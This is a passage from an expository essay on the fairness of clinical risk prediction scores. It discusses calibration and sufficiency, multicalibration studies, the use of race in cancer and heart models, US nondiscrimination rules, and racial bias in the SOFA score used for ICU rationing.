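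Calibration by race therefore establishes what Emily's score means only if race is the right class for her, meaning that nothing else about her would change the estimate. The same would have to hold for everyone with a score. Hu finds this assumption "bordering on wishful thinking". Checking every possible group would not solve the problem, because only a perfect predictor is calibrated in all of them. For any other score, one could form a group from exactly the people it got wrong. If doctors could find the right class for each patient, they could look up the patient's risk directly and would not need calibration to reassure them.

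A defender might reply that the claim is about groups, meaning that women who score 8 have the same average risk as men who score 8. Hu answers that this is "cold comfort" to the person with the score, since nobody receives a score as a woman or as a white person. Hedden holds that miscalibration is unfair to individuals because of their group. Hu replies that an algorithm usually combines many features, so Emily's score may be wrong for some reason other than her being a woman, and one cannot tell from group statistics whether that is the case.

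Hu's claim about perfect predictors relies on groups that nobody could identify in advance. Hébert-Johnson, Kim and colleagues (2017), in *Calibration for the (Computationally-Identifiable) Masses*, illustrate the problem with a ten-day forecast for two cities. The forecast gives a chance of rain of 80% every day in one city and 20% in the other, and it rains on eight days in the first and two in the second. The mayor of the wetter city could complain that the forecast overstated the chance of rain on her two sunny days, but nobody could have identified those days beforehand. If we allow only groups identifiable before the outcome, Hedden's coin labels are calibrated in every group, although they often fail to predict the toss.

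The rest of Hu's argument still holds under this restriction. A real score falls short of the best estimate that the patient's records allow, and that estimate changes when a doctor orders another test. So even if the score passes a check by race, that cannot guarantee that a score of 8 means 80% for Emily.

This defeats a strong reading of calibration, but the test is still useful. If doctors treated everyone whose risk is above 75%, then in Hu's example they would treat every woman with a score of 8, although these women's average risk is only 67.5%. Checking calibration by sex would reveal the error, and doctors could correct it without knowing Emily's true probability. Doctors can therefore act on a failure in a group they can identify, but a pass only rules out an average error in the groups they checked. Hu accepts that calibration may have another justification, and that people who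 use it as a diagnostic tool have little reason to change their minds. Group averages, in which she finds little comfort, also matter more in medicine than her examples suggest, because a guideline applies one threshold to millions of people and its benefit is the total across all of them.

Somebody still has to choose the groups. The philosopher Benjamin Eva, whose work Hu discusses, would choose socially significant groups in advance and let errors within each group offset each other. In his example, an algorithm scores drivers by their credit record alone. Among drivers with a score of 5%, the real risk is 3.75% for the young and 2.5% for the old. Among those with a score of 10%, it is 3.75% for the young and 5% for the old. Eva considers this fair to both age groups because neither does worse overall. Hu objects on behalf of old drivers with good credit, who are safer than young drivers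 with the same score.

### Who loses when scores are miscalibrated

Loi and Heitz (2022), in *Is calibration a fairness requirement?*, ask who ends up worse off and set aside the question of meaning. They treat unfairness as wrongful discrimination between socially salient groups, such as men and women, and work through two cases.

In the first example, Ann and Bob use a system that predicts how likely they are to enjoy a film. Watching a film they like is worth 1 to them, watching one they dislike is worth -1, and not watching is worth 0, so they should watch whenever the probability is above 50%. If the probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 100%, Ann, whose scores are accurate, gains an average of 0.25 per recommendation. The scores for men are miscalibrated, so Bob watches some films he will probably dislike and misses others he would probably enjoy. He gains less than Ann because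 he is a man, and Loi and Heitz call this discrimination.

Equal error rates would not protect him. Suppose men and women wrongly choose to watch the same number of films, but the men have a 10% chance of enjoying each one and the women have a 40% chance. The expected loss from each wrong choice is then 0.8 for men and 0.2 for women.

In the second case, a judge uses a yes-or-no prediction of reoffending to decide on parole. Loi and Heitz count only the harm to prisoners who are kept in prison although they would not have reoffended. If, among prisoners who would not have reoffended, the same share of men and women are kept in prison, neither sex is worse off by that measure, even though the prediction violates sufficiency. Loi and Heitz conclude that fairness requires sufficiency in some uses of a score but not in others. The parole result depends heavily on what counts as harm, and they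 acknowledge that other models could lead to other requirements.

A patient who uses her own risk score to decide whether to take a statin is in the same position as Ann and Bob. She acts on the number itself and bears the consequences if it is wrong, so the argument for calibration applies fully to her.

### Multicalibration

Hébert-Johnson and colleagues wanted a guarantee stronger than calibration in a few large groups but weaker than perfect prediction. They were concerned about a lender like the redlining bank, whose calibrated scores hurt the members of a disadvantaged group who would repay. Their solution, multicalibration, requires a score to be calibrated, within a small tolerance, in every group on a long list. The groups can overlap, and the list might include every combination of four recorded attributes. If one of these combinations picks out the people who would repay, the lender's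 score must be accurate for them too.

An algorithm can produce such a score from almost any existing one:

1. List the groups, and divide the scores into narrow ranges.
2. In each group and score range, compare the average score with the observed event rate.
3. Where the difference is larger than the tolerance, shift the scores of everyone in that group and range by the difference.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 with the new scores until no difference exceeds the tolerance.

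In this invented example, all 4,000 patients start with a score of 10%, and 400 of them have the event, so the score is calibrated overall. The list contains four groups (women, men, immigrants and people born in the country), and the tolerance is two percentage points.

| | Patients | Events | Score at start | After round 1 | After round 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Women born in the country | 1,600 | 112 (7%) | 10% | 10% | 7% |
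| Men born in the country | 1,600 | 160 (10%) | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| Immigrant women | 400 | 60 (15%) | 10% | 16% | 16% |
| Immigrant men | 400 | 68 (17%) | 10% | 16% | 16% |

At the start, the event rate is 8.6% among women, 11.4% among men and 8.5% among people born in the country, all within two points of the score. Among immigrants it is 16%, so round 1 raises their scores by six points.

The algorithm then checks each group again at each score. The women who still have a score of 10% were all born in the country, and only 7% of them have the event. When all women had the same score, the higher risk of immigrant women hid this error. Round 2 lowers the scores of women born in the country by three points. Every remaining difference is one point or less, so the algorithm stops. It has corrected these women's scores even though their combination of sex and birthplace was not on the list.

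The algorithm has to stop because each correction brings the scores closer to the real risks. If a fraction w of patients have scores that are wrong by δ on average, shifting those scores by δ reduces the average squared error by w × δ². Round 1 reduces it by 0.2 × 0.06² = 0.00072, and round 2 by 0.4 × 0.03² = 0.00036. Measured against the rates in the table, the error started at 0.00110, so 0.00002 is left. The algorithm ignores very small sets of patients, so every correction reduces the error by at least some minimum amount. Since the error cannot fall below zero, the number of corrections is limited.

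For the same reason, multicalibration does not increase a score's squared error. In the statin studies, by contrast, strong penalties for unequal error rates lowered net benefit.

The number of patients needed grows slowly with the number of groups but quickly as the groups get smaller. In the simplest version of the analysis, it is proportional to log(number of groups)/(α⁶γ⁶), where α is the tolerance and γ is the smallest group's share of the population. Going from 100 groups to 10,000 only doubles the requirement, whereas halving the smallest group's share multiplies it by 64. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues improve on this bound. They also add safeguards because an algorithm that checks the same patients repeatedly may start to correct for chance patterns.

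Hu thinks multicalibration helps only to the extent that it comes closer to solving the reference class problem. In the example, immigrant women and men both get a score of 16%, although their rates are 15% and 17%, and an attribute missing from the list could divide them further. A longer list of attributes allows fewer such errors, but it can never guarantee that an individual patient's score is right. That may still be enough for a health system that wants to find and reduce its errors.

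### Heart and fracture scores at Clalit

Barda, Yona and colleagues (2021), in *Addressing bias in prediction models by improving subpopulation calibration*, tried an adapted version of the algorithm on members of Clalit, an Israeli health insurer. They applied it to the Pooled Cohort Equations for 1,021,041 patients aged 40 to 79, and to FRAX, a score for the risk of fractures from osteoporosis, for 1,116,324 patients aged 50 to 90. They defined hundreds of subgroups by combining age, sex, ethnicity, socioeconomic status and immigration history.

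In preliminary results from 2019, both scores' predictions matched observed events to within about 1% overall, after an adjustment for the local population. But the heart score was off by a factor of at least 1.49 in one direction for a fifth of the subgroups, and by a factor of at least 1.23 in the other direction for another fifth.

| Ratio between predicted and observed events, across subgroups | Heart score | Fracture score |
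|---|---|---|
| Middle three fifths of subgroups, before | 0.81 to 1.49 | 0.87 to 1.25 |
| Middle three fifths of subgroups, after | 0.97 to 1.07 | 0.95 to 1.03 |
| Change in C statistic | +0.12% | +0.31% |

In the published study, the algorithm reduced the variance of these ratios across subgroups by 98.8% for the heart score and 94.3% for the fracture score. The standard deviation fell to about a ninth of its original size for the heart score and about a quarter for the fracture score. The C statistic hardly changed, so improving calibration in the subgroups did not make the ranking worse.

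*Bias Mitigation Across the Healthcare Artificial Intelligence Lifecycle*, a 2026 review, notes that Barda and colleagues held out 30% of the patients for testing. The improvement is therefore not just a close fit to the data that produced the corrections. But the test patients came from the same insurer and the same years, and the study had no outside dataset. Like the Framingham researchers' Puerto Rican baseline, the corrections may not suit other populations. Kapash, Barda and colleagues (2025) addressed this problem in *Multiaccuracy for Subpopulation Calibration Over Distribution Shift in Medical Prediction Models*. They used multiaccuracy, a weaker condition that requires only mean calibration in each group, and noted that its value when patients change over time or between places had been suggested only in theory.

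### Errors measured as ratios

The tolerance in multicalibration is measured in percentage points, which makes it strict for high risks and loose for low ones. With a tolerance of one point, a score of 40% can correspond to real risks from 39% to 41%. A score of 2% can correspond to real risks from 1% to 3%, so one group could have three times the risk of another group with the same score.

William La Cava, Elle Lett and Guangya Wan raised this problem in *Fair Admission Risk Prediction with Proportional Multicalibration* (2023). They were predicting which emergency department patients a hospital would admit. A multicalibrated model can have larger percentage errors in groups with low admission rates, and doctors who notice this may learn to distrust its predictions for those groups. Proportional multicalibration therefore limits the error as a fraction of the observed rate:

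|observed rate − score| / observed rate ≤ α, in every listed group and score range.

This also limits differential calibration, the ratio of two groups' observed rates at the same score, which directly measures how close a model comes to sufficiency. If α is 10%, each group's observed rate at a score r must lie between r/1.1 and r/0.9, so the ratio between any two groups is at most 1.1/0.9, or about 1.22, whether r is 2% or 40%. In the emergency data, the method improved these measures across intersecting groups with almost no loss in predictive performance.

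Ratios are less suitable when one treatment threshold matters more than the rest of the scale, because net benefit depends on how many percentage points separate a patient's risk from the threshold. At a score of 20%, a proportional tolerance of 10% allows real risks from 18.2% to 22.2%, which may be too loose for a decision about surgery. The same tolerance requires precision at a score of 0.5% that would not change anyone's treatment.

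### Searching for groups that nobody listed

Multicalibration still requires someone to list the groups or attributes. Neher and Wolfson (2026), in *A Statistical Framework for Data-Driven Discovery of Differential Performance*, search the data for the groups instead. Their "unfairness tree" repeatedly divides patients wherever the predictions fit worst.

For each attribute, the method compares the distribution of observed events with the distribution of predicted ones. If patients under 60 account for 20% of predicted deaths but 28% of observed deaths, for example, the gap at age 60 is eight percentage points. The method finds the largest gap for each attribute, then shuffles the patients' outcomes and predictions 500 times to estimate how often chance would produce a gap as large. It splits the patients on the attribute with the strongest evidence, then searches again within each part until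 no attribute passes the test or the tree is five levels deep.

In simulations with 1,000 patients, the tree split in 4.8% of runs when the model was well calibrated, close to the intended 5%, and in 94% when the model was strongly miscalibrated. The tree was much worse at detecting small errors and at identifying which combinations of attributes caused them.

Neher and Wolfson then tested six models that predict death within 30 days of a heart attack, using 30,510 patients from a trial in the early 1990s. The models ranged from a formula based on age and heart failure severity to a random forest with 17 predictors. Overall, all six had similar C statistics, between about 0.78 and 0.82, and were generally well calibrated. But one established model substantially underestimated risk for 5,013 patients outside the United States who had no earlier cardiovascular disease and had waited a long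 time for relief. It overestimated risk for 5,993 American patients with less severe heart attacks. Most of the groups the trees found depended on three or more attributes, so separate checks by age, sex and country could easily have missed them.

Many of the patterns recurred in patients set aside for testing, most reliably after the researchers dropped groups smaller than 50. That minimum is still very low, because if 7% of patients die, a group of 50 includes three or four deaths, and a calibration curve needs about 200 deaths. Neher and Wolfson call their estimates exploratory because a search for the largest errors tends to exaggerate them.

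The calibration version of the tree also tests less than sufficiency requires. Like mean calibration, it compares totals, so opposite errors at different scores can cancel out. Because it compares shares of events, it also would not detect a model that doubled everyone's risk.

Neher and Wolfson say that their method detects "differential performance", which may or may not be unfair. Foreign patients who waited a long time for relief are not a socially salient group in Loi and Heitz's sense. But a model that underestimates their risk still endangers them, so doctors have a reason to correct it whether or not it counts as discrimination.

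### Small groups, missing attributes and the wrong outcome

When patients are divided by enough attributes, every group becomes too small to check. *Same Hospital, Different Outcome*, a 2026 study of stroke patients in northern Israel, fitted a model of death in hospital to 487 patients without using their ethnicity. The model predicted 41 deaths, and 41 occurred. Among Jewish patients, it predicted 25.4 deaths and 31 occurred, an observed-to-expected ratio of 1.22 (95% confidence interval 0.86 to 1.73). Among Arab patients, it predicted 15.6 deaths and 10 occurred, a ratio of 0.64 (0.35 to 1.19). These intervals are consistent with accurate predictions in both groups and also with serious errors in opposite directions. Dividing the ten Arab patients who died by sex and age as well would leave very few deaths in each group.

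Barda and colleagues avoided this problem by using only subgroups of at least 5,000 patients. A subgroup of that size has 200 events if 4% of its patients have the event. Smaller minorities benefit only from corrections to the larger groups they belong to, even though the original developers often had the fewest records for these patients.

The algorithm also needs good records of every attribute on the list. *Developing a COVID-19 mortality risk prediction model* (2020) used multicalibration to fit an existing model to reported death rates by age and sex. The team had planned to do the same for people with particular illnesses, but dropped the idea because they doubted the quality of the published Chinese data. If no one records patients' income or migration history, an algorithm cannot correct errors that vary with them, except where other attributes reveal them. Where the records exist,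 the corrected score depends on them. At Clalit, two patients with the same blood pressure and cholesterol could get different heart scores because of their ethnicity, which PREVENT's developers wanted to avoid.

Calibrating a score in more groups does not help if the score predicts the wrong outcome. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues set out to prevent discrimination that arises while an algorithm learns from data, and they leave aside bias in the data. Their method would have adjusted the care-management score to match recorded costs in every group on the list. Including race in that list would probably have lowered Black patients' scores, as happened when Mhasawade and colleagues added race to a model of cost.

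## Colorectal cancer recurrence predicted with and without race

Clalit's corrected heart score used each patient's ethnicity, but PREVENT's developers left race out. Khor, Haupt and colleagues (2023), in *Racial and Ethnic Bias in Risk Prediction Models for Colorectal Cancer Recurrence*, tried both approaches on the same patients. They judged their models by calibration, discrimination and net benefit, as medical researchers usually do, and also by error rates and predictive values, the measures at issue in the COMPAS dispute.

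The models predict whether colorectal cancer will return after surgery, which could help doctors decide how closely to monitor each patient. The study covered 4,230 members of Kaiser Permanente Southern California who had surgery for stage I to III cancer between 2008 and 2013. Khor and colleagues fitted four survival models:

- The race-neutral model omits race and ethnicity.
- The race-sensitive model includes them and lets their effect vary with the stage of the cancer.
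- The interaction model lets the effect of every predictor differ between groups.
- The race-stratified approach fits a separate model for each group.

The researchers divided the patients into five parts, fitted each model to four and predicted three-year risk in the fifth, then repeated this until every patient had a prediction. Patients with a predicted risk of 5% or more, about three quarters of the total, counted as high risk. The researchers chose this low threshold because missing a recurrence does far more harm than an unnecessary test. At this threshold, finding one recurrence offsets monitoring 19 patients needlessly in the net benefit calculation.

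### Results by group

The race-neutral model had a perfect calibration slope of 1.00 overall, but the slope was 1.51 for Black patients (95% confidence interval 1.08 to 1.93). Its predictions for them were therefore too close to the average. When the model included race, the slope for Black patients fell to 1.09 (0.76 to 1.45).

The table compares the two models at the 5% threshold. Standardised net benefit is net benefit divided by the event rate, so 100% would mean finding every recurrence without monitoring anyone needlessly.

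| | White | Black | Hispanic | Asian or Pacific Islander |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patients | 2,249 | 554 | 937 | 490 |
| Recurrence within three years | 9.5% | 13.8% | 13.0% | 12.5% |
| C statistic, race-neutral | 0.76 | 0.79 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| C statistic, race-sensitive | 0.76 | 0.76 | 0.71 | 0.71 |
| False positive rate, race-neutral | 69.1% | 65.0% | 70.0% | 64.4% |
| False positive rate, race-sensitive | 64.1% | 74.9% | 75.7% | 81.9% |
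| False negative rate, race-neutral | 3.1% | 8.3% | 12.0% | 10.0% |
| False negative rate, race-sensitive | 7.9% | 7.0% | 9.2% | 1.6% |
| Recurrence among flagged patients, race-neutral | 13.0% | 20.1% | 16.9% | 16.3% |
| Recurrence among flagged patients, race-sensitive | 13.3% | 18.1% | 16.3% | 14.4% |
| Recurrence among the others, race-neutral | 1.2% | 4.4% | 6.4% | 4.0% |
| Recurrence among the others, race-sensitive | 2.4% | 4.6% | 6.1% | 1.3% |
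| Standardised net benefit, race-neutral | 62.7% | 72.5% | 65.2% | 65.7% |
| Standardised net benefit, race-sensitive | 60.4% | 70.9% | 66.2% | 67.5% |
| Standardised net benefit of flagging everyone | 50.5% | 70.5% | 67.5% | 62.3% |

Khor and colleagues conclude that including race made the model fairer in calibration, discrimination, predictive values and false negative rates. The evidence is strongest for calibration. The C statistics became more similar across racial groups, but only because the figure for Black patients fell from 0.79 to 0.76, and no group's figure rose.

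Including race made false positive rates much less equal across groups. The race-sensitive model gave higher scores to Black, Hispanic and Asian patients, who had more recurrences, and lower scores to White patients. The share of Asian patients flagged rose from about 68% to 84%. Chouldechova, and Kleinberg and colleagues, described this conflict, which arises when base rates differ between groups.

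The next table gives the gap between the highest and lowest group for all four models, in percentage points except for the C statistic.

| Gap between groups | Race-neutral | Race-sensitive | Interaction | Race-stratified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C statistic | 0.073 | 0.047 | 0.070 | 0.072 |
| False positive rate | 5.6 | 17.8 | 18.9 | 24.1 |
| False negative rate | 8.9 | 7.6 | 2.6 | 1.2 |
| Positive predictive value | 7.1 | 4.9 | 6.9 | 5.5 |
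| Negative predictive value | 5.1 | 4.8 | 6.3 | 6.3 |

Only the change in false positive rates between the race-neutral and race-sensitive models is large compared with its uncertainty. The other confidence intervals overlap heavily. These gaps also can't be negative, so chance inflates them, much as it inflates expected calibration error in small groups. In the race-stratified model, the estimated gap in false negative rates is 1.2 points, which is below its own confidence interval of 1.7 to 13.1.

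The smaller groups had few recurrences, roughly 60 among Asian patients and 75 among Black patients. The fall in the false negative rate for Asian patients, from 10.0% to 1.6%, amounts to about five people. Small numbers probably also explain why the two more flexible models did worse. The interaction model's calibration slope was 0.83 overall and 0.58 for Asian patients, so its predictions were too extreme.

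For Hispanic patients, neither model worked well at the 5% threshold. The recurrence rate among those predicted to be below 5% was 6.4% with the race-neutral model and 6.1% with the model that included race. By the study's standard, these patients should have had close monitoring, so flagging every Hispanic patient gave a higher net benefit than using any of the four models.

Across all patients, net benefit was slightly lower with race (64.6%) than without it (65.4%). Much of the loss was among White patients. The model with race flagged about 110 fewer of them but missed about ten more recurrences, so about 9% of the people it moved below the 5% threshold had a recurrence. Ten recurrences are too few to prove that the change did harm, but they show that better calibration across the whole range of risk does not always improve decisions at a single threshold.

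### A bladder cancer team chooses separation

Khor and colleagues reported several criteria and cited Hedden's defence of calibration. In *Survival After Radical Cystectomy for Bladder Cancer* (2024), Carbunaru, Neshatvar and colleagues had to choose one, because they wanted to adjust their model to satisfy it. They used the records of 16,481 American patients to predict who would die within five years of having their bladder removed.

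The researchers considered sufficiency, and described its advantage as similar calibration for all groups without directly penalising the model's performance in any of them. They chose equalised odds instead because they wanted to reduce known disparities in bladder cancer by making error rates equal, saw no major risk of bias in the recorded outcome, and thought true and false positives equally important. Their adjustment raised the equalised odds ratio, which is 1 when error rates are equal, from 0.62 to 0.75.

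About 75% of the patients died within five years, and the adjusted model predicted death for 97% of those who died and 82% of those who survived. It was right 76.6% of the time, compared with 74.6% for a rule that predicts death for everyone. Carbunaru and colleagues want to help doctors counsel patients, but a yes-or-no prediction is of little use for that. A patient would want to know whether her chance of surviving is 10% or 40%, and sufficiency concerns whether that number is equally reliable for every group.

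### How omitting race can break sufficiency

Let X stand for all the predictors except race, and let m(x, a) be the real risk of a patient with predictor values x in group a. The best possible score without race averages this risk over the groups, weighted by each group's share of the patients with those predictor values:

R(x) = Σₐ P(A = a | X = x) × m(x, a).

Among people in group a with a score of r, the outcome rate is the average of m(X, a). If one group has a higher risk than another at every x that produces this score, its outcome rate will be above r and the other group's below it. Sufficiency then fails, even though no model using only the same predictors could be more accurate.

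In this invented example, cancer stage is the only predictor, and each patient's score is the recurrence rate at their stage for both groups combined.

| | Group 1 | Group 2 | Score without group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early stage | 60 of 1,500 (4%) | 40 of 500 (8%) | 5% |
| Late stage | 240 of 1,500 (16%) | 120 of 500 (24%) | 18% |

A score of 5% means a 4% risk in group 1 and an 8% risk in group 2. The error is three times as large in group 2 because group 1 is larger and counts for more in the average. If doctors closely monitor only patients who score 6% or above, they will leave out early-stage patients in group 2 whose real risk is above that threshold.

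A score that omits race still satisfies sufficiency if the other predictors account for the difference between groups. Suppose the risk of recurrence is 5% for early-stage cancer and 18% for late-stage cancer in both groups, but group 2 has more late-stage cancers. Group 2 will have more recurrences overall, but patients with the same score will have the same risk in both groups. Sufficiency also holds if the other predictors reveal each patient's group, or if differences in opposite directions cancel out among patients with the same score.

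A weak effect of race in a fitted model does not prove that omitting race is harmless. *Risk prediction of advanced colorectal neoplasia varies by race* found that Black patients had 1.08 times the odds of cancer or an advanced precancerous growth that White patients had, after adjustment for the other predictors. But the confidence interval ran from 0.75 to 1.54, and separate models for the two groups shared only two predictors.

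When leaving race out of a score causes errors, adding a better predictor may correct them more precisely than adding race would. Suppose the early-stage difference between the groups in the table comes entirely from a tumour marker. Patients with the marker have a 12% risk, and those without it have a 2% risk. In each group, 300 early-stage patients have the marker. With a threshold of 6%, a score based on stage and group would flag all 500 early-stage patients in group 2, including 200 with a 2% risk, and none of the 300 in group 1 with a 12% risk. A score based on stage and the marker would flag the 600 patients with the marker without using group. Khor and colleagues note that researchers have replaced race with other factors in some clinical models without making them less accurate for any group.

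### Family history recorded less reliably

A predictor included in a model can mean something different in each group. In *Race adjustments in clinical algorithms can help correct for racial disparities*, Zink, Obermeyer and Pierson (2024) examined family history of colorectal cancer among 77,836 adults in the southeastern United States, 69% of them Black. Black participants were less likely than White participants to report a family history (5.9% versus 8.4%) and more likely not to know (7.2% versus 4.4%), although they developed slightly more cancer.

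Among White participants, a reported family history raised the odds of cancer within ten years by a factor of 1.74. Among Black participants the factor was 0.98, so a reported history was almost useless for predicting cancer. A model without race has to give family history the same weight for everyone. Zink and colleagues' race-blind model gave it a factor of 1.26, too low for White participants and too high for Black participants. The model also made no distinction by race among participants with no reported history, although the Black participants in that group had 1.38 times the odds of cancer of the White participants.

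The race-blind model underestimated Black participants' risk and overestimated White participants' risk. Adding race, and letting the effect of family history vary by race, improved calibration in both groups. Black participants' share of the half with the highest predicted risk rose from 66.1% to 74.4%. The C statistic for Black participants rose only from 0.608 to 0.611, so a study that measured only discrimination would have found almost no difference between the models.

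Zink and colleagues attribute much of this to under-reporting, but missing reports alone would not weaken the link so much. If 8.4% of both groups had a family history with the same effect, and Black participants failed to report some of it at random, about 2.7% of those with no reported history would have an unreported one. That would lower the factor only from 1.74 to about 1.71. Mistaken reports of relatives' cancers could weaken the link further. The researchers acknowledge that other effects may contribute, but the race-blind score failed sufficiency whatever the cause. Their results held when they coded family history differently and controlled for education, income and insurance.

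### How many decisions change

These errors matter to a patient only if they change what happens to her. In *A Framework for Considering the Value of Race and Ethnicity*, Coots, Saghafian and colleagues (2025) counted the decisions that changed when they removed race from three existing scores. They removed it by taking the weighted average in the formula above.

| | Heart disease (statins) | Breast cancer (preventive drugs) | Lung cancer (CT screening) |
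|---|---|---|---|
| Treatment threshold | 7.5% | 1.67% | 2.0% |
| Same decision with and without race | 98% | 97% | 95% |
| Net benefit without race, per 10,000 people | 388 | 11 | 158 |
| Gain from including race, per 10,000 people | 2.0 | 0.49 | 1.76 |

One unit of net benefit here is the benefit of treating or screening one person who has, or would develop, the disease. Without race, the scores were badly miscalibrated for some groups and underestimated Black people's risk of heart disease and lung cancer. But including race increased net benefit by at most 17 units per 10,000 people in any racial or ethnic group.

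Most people are too far from the threshold for the correction to change their treatment, and those near it gain little from a change. On this scale, treating someone with risk r is worth r minus the threshold. A patient with a real risk of 8.5% who misses a statin because her score is 7% loses 0.01 units. If 2% of people lose that much, the total loss is 2 units per 10,000 people, which matches the result for heart disease.

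Coots, Saghafian and colleagues (2023) had found the same pattern for diabetes in *Reevaluating the Role of Race and Ethnicity in Diabetes Screening*. In the recurrence study, the shares of patients flagged imply that including race changed the classification of at least 7% of patients. That is more than in any of these three examples, but net benefit still barely changed.

Whether to use race matters more when treatment is scarce. If only people with a heart risk above 12% could get statins, using race would gain about 80 units per 10,000 Black patients. A patient with a real risk of 15% but a race-blind score of 11% would be denied statins and lose 0.075 units, because the cut-off is far above the 7.5% at which treatment becomes worthwhile.

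All these figures depend on the assumption that the scores that use race are accurate. The heart score, the Pooled Cohort Equations, greatly overestimated risk in several cohorts, so the study estimates how much including race would help if the model were correct. A small gain per person can also add up, since two units per 10,000 people is 2,000 units among ten million.

### Objections to using race

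The best-known warning comes from a kidney test. For years, laboratories raised the estimated kidney function of Black patients by about 16%, based on the conjecture that greater muscle mass explained their higher levels of creatinine, a waste product in the blood. *Clinical Algorithms and the Legacy of Race-Based Correction* reports that this adjustment delayed diagnoses and eligibility for transplants. For example, if patients qualified at an estimate of 20 or below, a Black patient with an unadjusted estimate of 18 would have been recorded at about 21 and would not have qualified. Critics also fear that such adjustments encourage doctors to treat race as a biological fact and that they reinforce stereotypes.

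Another objection is that a model that uses race can perpetuate past injustice. Khor and colleagues attribute the differences in recurrence to systemic racism and call including race a short-term solution that does not remove those differences. In their setting, patients with higher scores get more monitoring, so an accurate score directs care to the groups with more recurrences. But where doctors give a scarce treatment to the patients most likely to survive, an equally accurate score could direct care away from those groups.

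The recorded outcome may be unjust too. Khor and colleagues identified recurrences from diagnosis codes and patterns of care. If doctors recorded a smaller share of one group's recurrences, a model that included race would wrongly lower that group's risk scores.

The objection from equal treatment holds that patients with the same clinical characteristics should get the same care whatever their race, and it applies even if the data are sound. In the two-group example, a score that used group would lead to close monitoring for an early-stage patient in group 2 but not for a patient at the same stage in group 1. Yet no score based only on stage could satisfy sufficiency in that example. Anyone who accepts the equal-treatment principle without exception must therefore tolerate cases where the same score corresponds to different risks in different groups, at least until someone finds the missing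 predictor.

The economist Charles Manski rejects most of these arguments. *What is the general Welfare?* (2025) says that advocates of removing race have not explained why a social category should be unsuitable as a predictor. In *Patient-Centered Appraisal of Race-Free Clinical Risk Assessment*, he argues that prediction does not require a causal explanation, and that it would be a serious mistake to stop trying to make risk assessment more accurate because some people take offence.

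Manski's case is most convincing when a patient uses the score to decide about her own care and nobody else loses by it. Even then, the gains that Coots and colleagues found are small enough that the objections could outweigh them, and that it is reasonable to look for a better predictor first. The gains are larger when care is rationed, but one patient's higher score can then deprive another of a place, so Manski's focus on the individual patient no longer covers everyone affected.

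Removing race also leaves some groups worse off. In *Effect of race and ethnicity on advanced breast cancer risk prediction*, a model with race was well calibrated in every group, while one without it overestimated risk in some groups and underestimated it in others. The model with race identified more of the Black and Hispanic women who would develop advanced cancer, but fewer of the Asian and White women who would.

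### What US law requires

Section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act, the 2010 health insurance law, prohibits discrimination by race, colour, national origin, sex, age or disability in health programmes that receive federal money. A 2024 rule applies this prohibition to "patient care decision support tools". eCFR's *Nondiscrimination in Health Programs or Activities* (2024), the government's online text of the rule, defines these to include automated and non-automated tools, so the rule covers paper score sheets as well as machine learning models.

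The Code of Federal Regulations' *Nondiscrimination in the use of patient care decision support tools* forbids hospitals and other covered organisations to discriminate through such tools. Since 1 May 2025, they have also had to make reasonable efforts to identify tools that use race or another protected characteristic as an input, and to reduce each tool's risk of discrimination. The rule does not ban race as an input. The Department of Health and Human Services (HHS), which enforces it, explained in a letter about AI that the rule does not require particular steps, so a hospital does not have to test for sufficiency or equal error rates.

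The duty to identify tools depends on their inputs, not on how well they work for each group. A recurrence model without race would still fall under the duty if it used age or sex, as most clinical scores do. The duty would not cover a tool with none of the listed inputs, even if the tool was badly miscalibrated by race, although the general ban on discrimination would still apply.

In October 2025 a federal court in Mississippi struck down the parts of the 2024 rule that extended sex discrimination to gender identity. A June notice in the Federal Register (2026) confirmed that the other provisions remained in force.

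A change to other rules may affect clinical scores more. In July 2026 HHS ended disparate-impact liability under its regulations for Title VI of the Civil Rights Act, which bans racial discrimination in federally funded programmes. Disparate impact means that a practice harms one group more than another without intent to discriminate. HHS said it would still consider statistical disparities as evidence of intentional discrimination.

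LeadingAge (2026), an association of non-profit providers of care for older people, describes the change as limited to Title VI. However, the Section 1557 rule requires hospitals to follow the prohibitions in the Title VI regulations, so removing some of those prohibitions may narrow Section 1557 too. A race-neutral model that underestimates Black patients' risk would typically be disparate impact, since nobody intended the error. HHS also removed a provision that had let organisations give special consideration to race to reach groups they were not serving adequately. A hospital might have cited that provision to defend a model that included race.

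## The SOFA score and the rationing of intensive care

In the recurrence study, a higher score led to more care for a patient. During the COVID-19 pandemic, US states planned to give priority to patients with lower scores if hospitals ran out of ventilators or intensive care beds, because lower scores indicated a lower risk of death. A score that overestimated one group's risk would therefore lower its members' priority.

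The score was SOFA (Sequential Organ Failure Assessment), which dates from 1996 and describes how badly a patient's organs are failing. It gives 0 to 4 points for each of six systems, for a total of 0 to 24:

- lungs, from the level of oxygen in the blood
- circulation, from blood pressure and the drugs needed to maintain it
- kidneys, from creatinine
- liver, from bilirubin, a pigment that the liver normally clears
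- clotting, from the number of platelets in the blood
- brain, from the Glasgow Coma Scale, a measure of consciousness.

The plans, known as crisis standards of care, replaced "first come, first served" with priority tiers based on SOFA. *Accuracy of the Sequential Organ Failure Assessment Score for In-Hospital Mortality* (Miller, Han and colleagues, 2021) examined three versions that many hospitals and states had copied.

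| Priority | Pennsylvania | New York | Maryland |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0–5 | 0–7 | 0–8 |
| Second | 6–8 | 8–11 | 9–11 |
| Third | 9–11 | 12 or more | 12–14 |
| Fourth | 12 or more | – | 15 or more |

In a severe shortage, only the first tier would get intensive care, and in a mild one, only the last tier would go without. The Pennsylvania and Maryland versions also lowered the priority of some patients with serious chronic illnesses. According to Penn LDI's *Racial Bias in Mortality Prediction Scores*, a 2021 post by one of the researchers, no hospital had yet needed to use its plan, so the estimates of harm below come from simulations.

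### Death rates at the same score

SOFA gives points rather than a probability, so researchers have to convert the points into a risk before they can check its calibration. They can check sufficiency without this conversion by comparing the death rates of Black and White patients with the same score.

Miller and colleagues used records of 111,885 intensive care stays at 118 US hospitals in 2014 and 2015, of which 16,688 were by Black patients and the rest by White patients. They took each patient's worst values from the 24 hours before and after admission. Sorted into the Pennsylvania tiers, the results were:

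| Priority | White patients in tier | Black patients in tier | Deaths, White | Deaths, Black |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 68.0% | 66.9% | 3.8% | 2.7% |
| Second | 19.8% | 20.7% | 12.4% | 10.9% |
| Third | 8.2% | 8.4% | 23.8% | 26.2% |
| Fourth | 3.9% | 4.0% | 50.1% | 47.7% |

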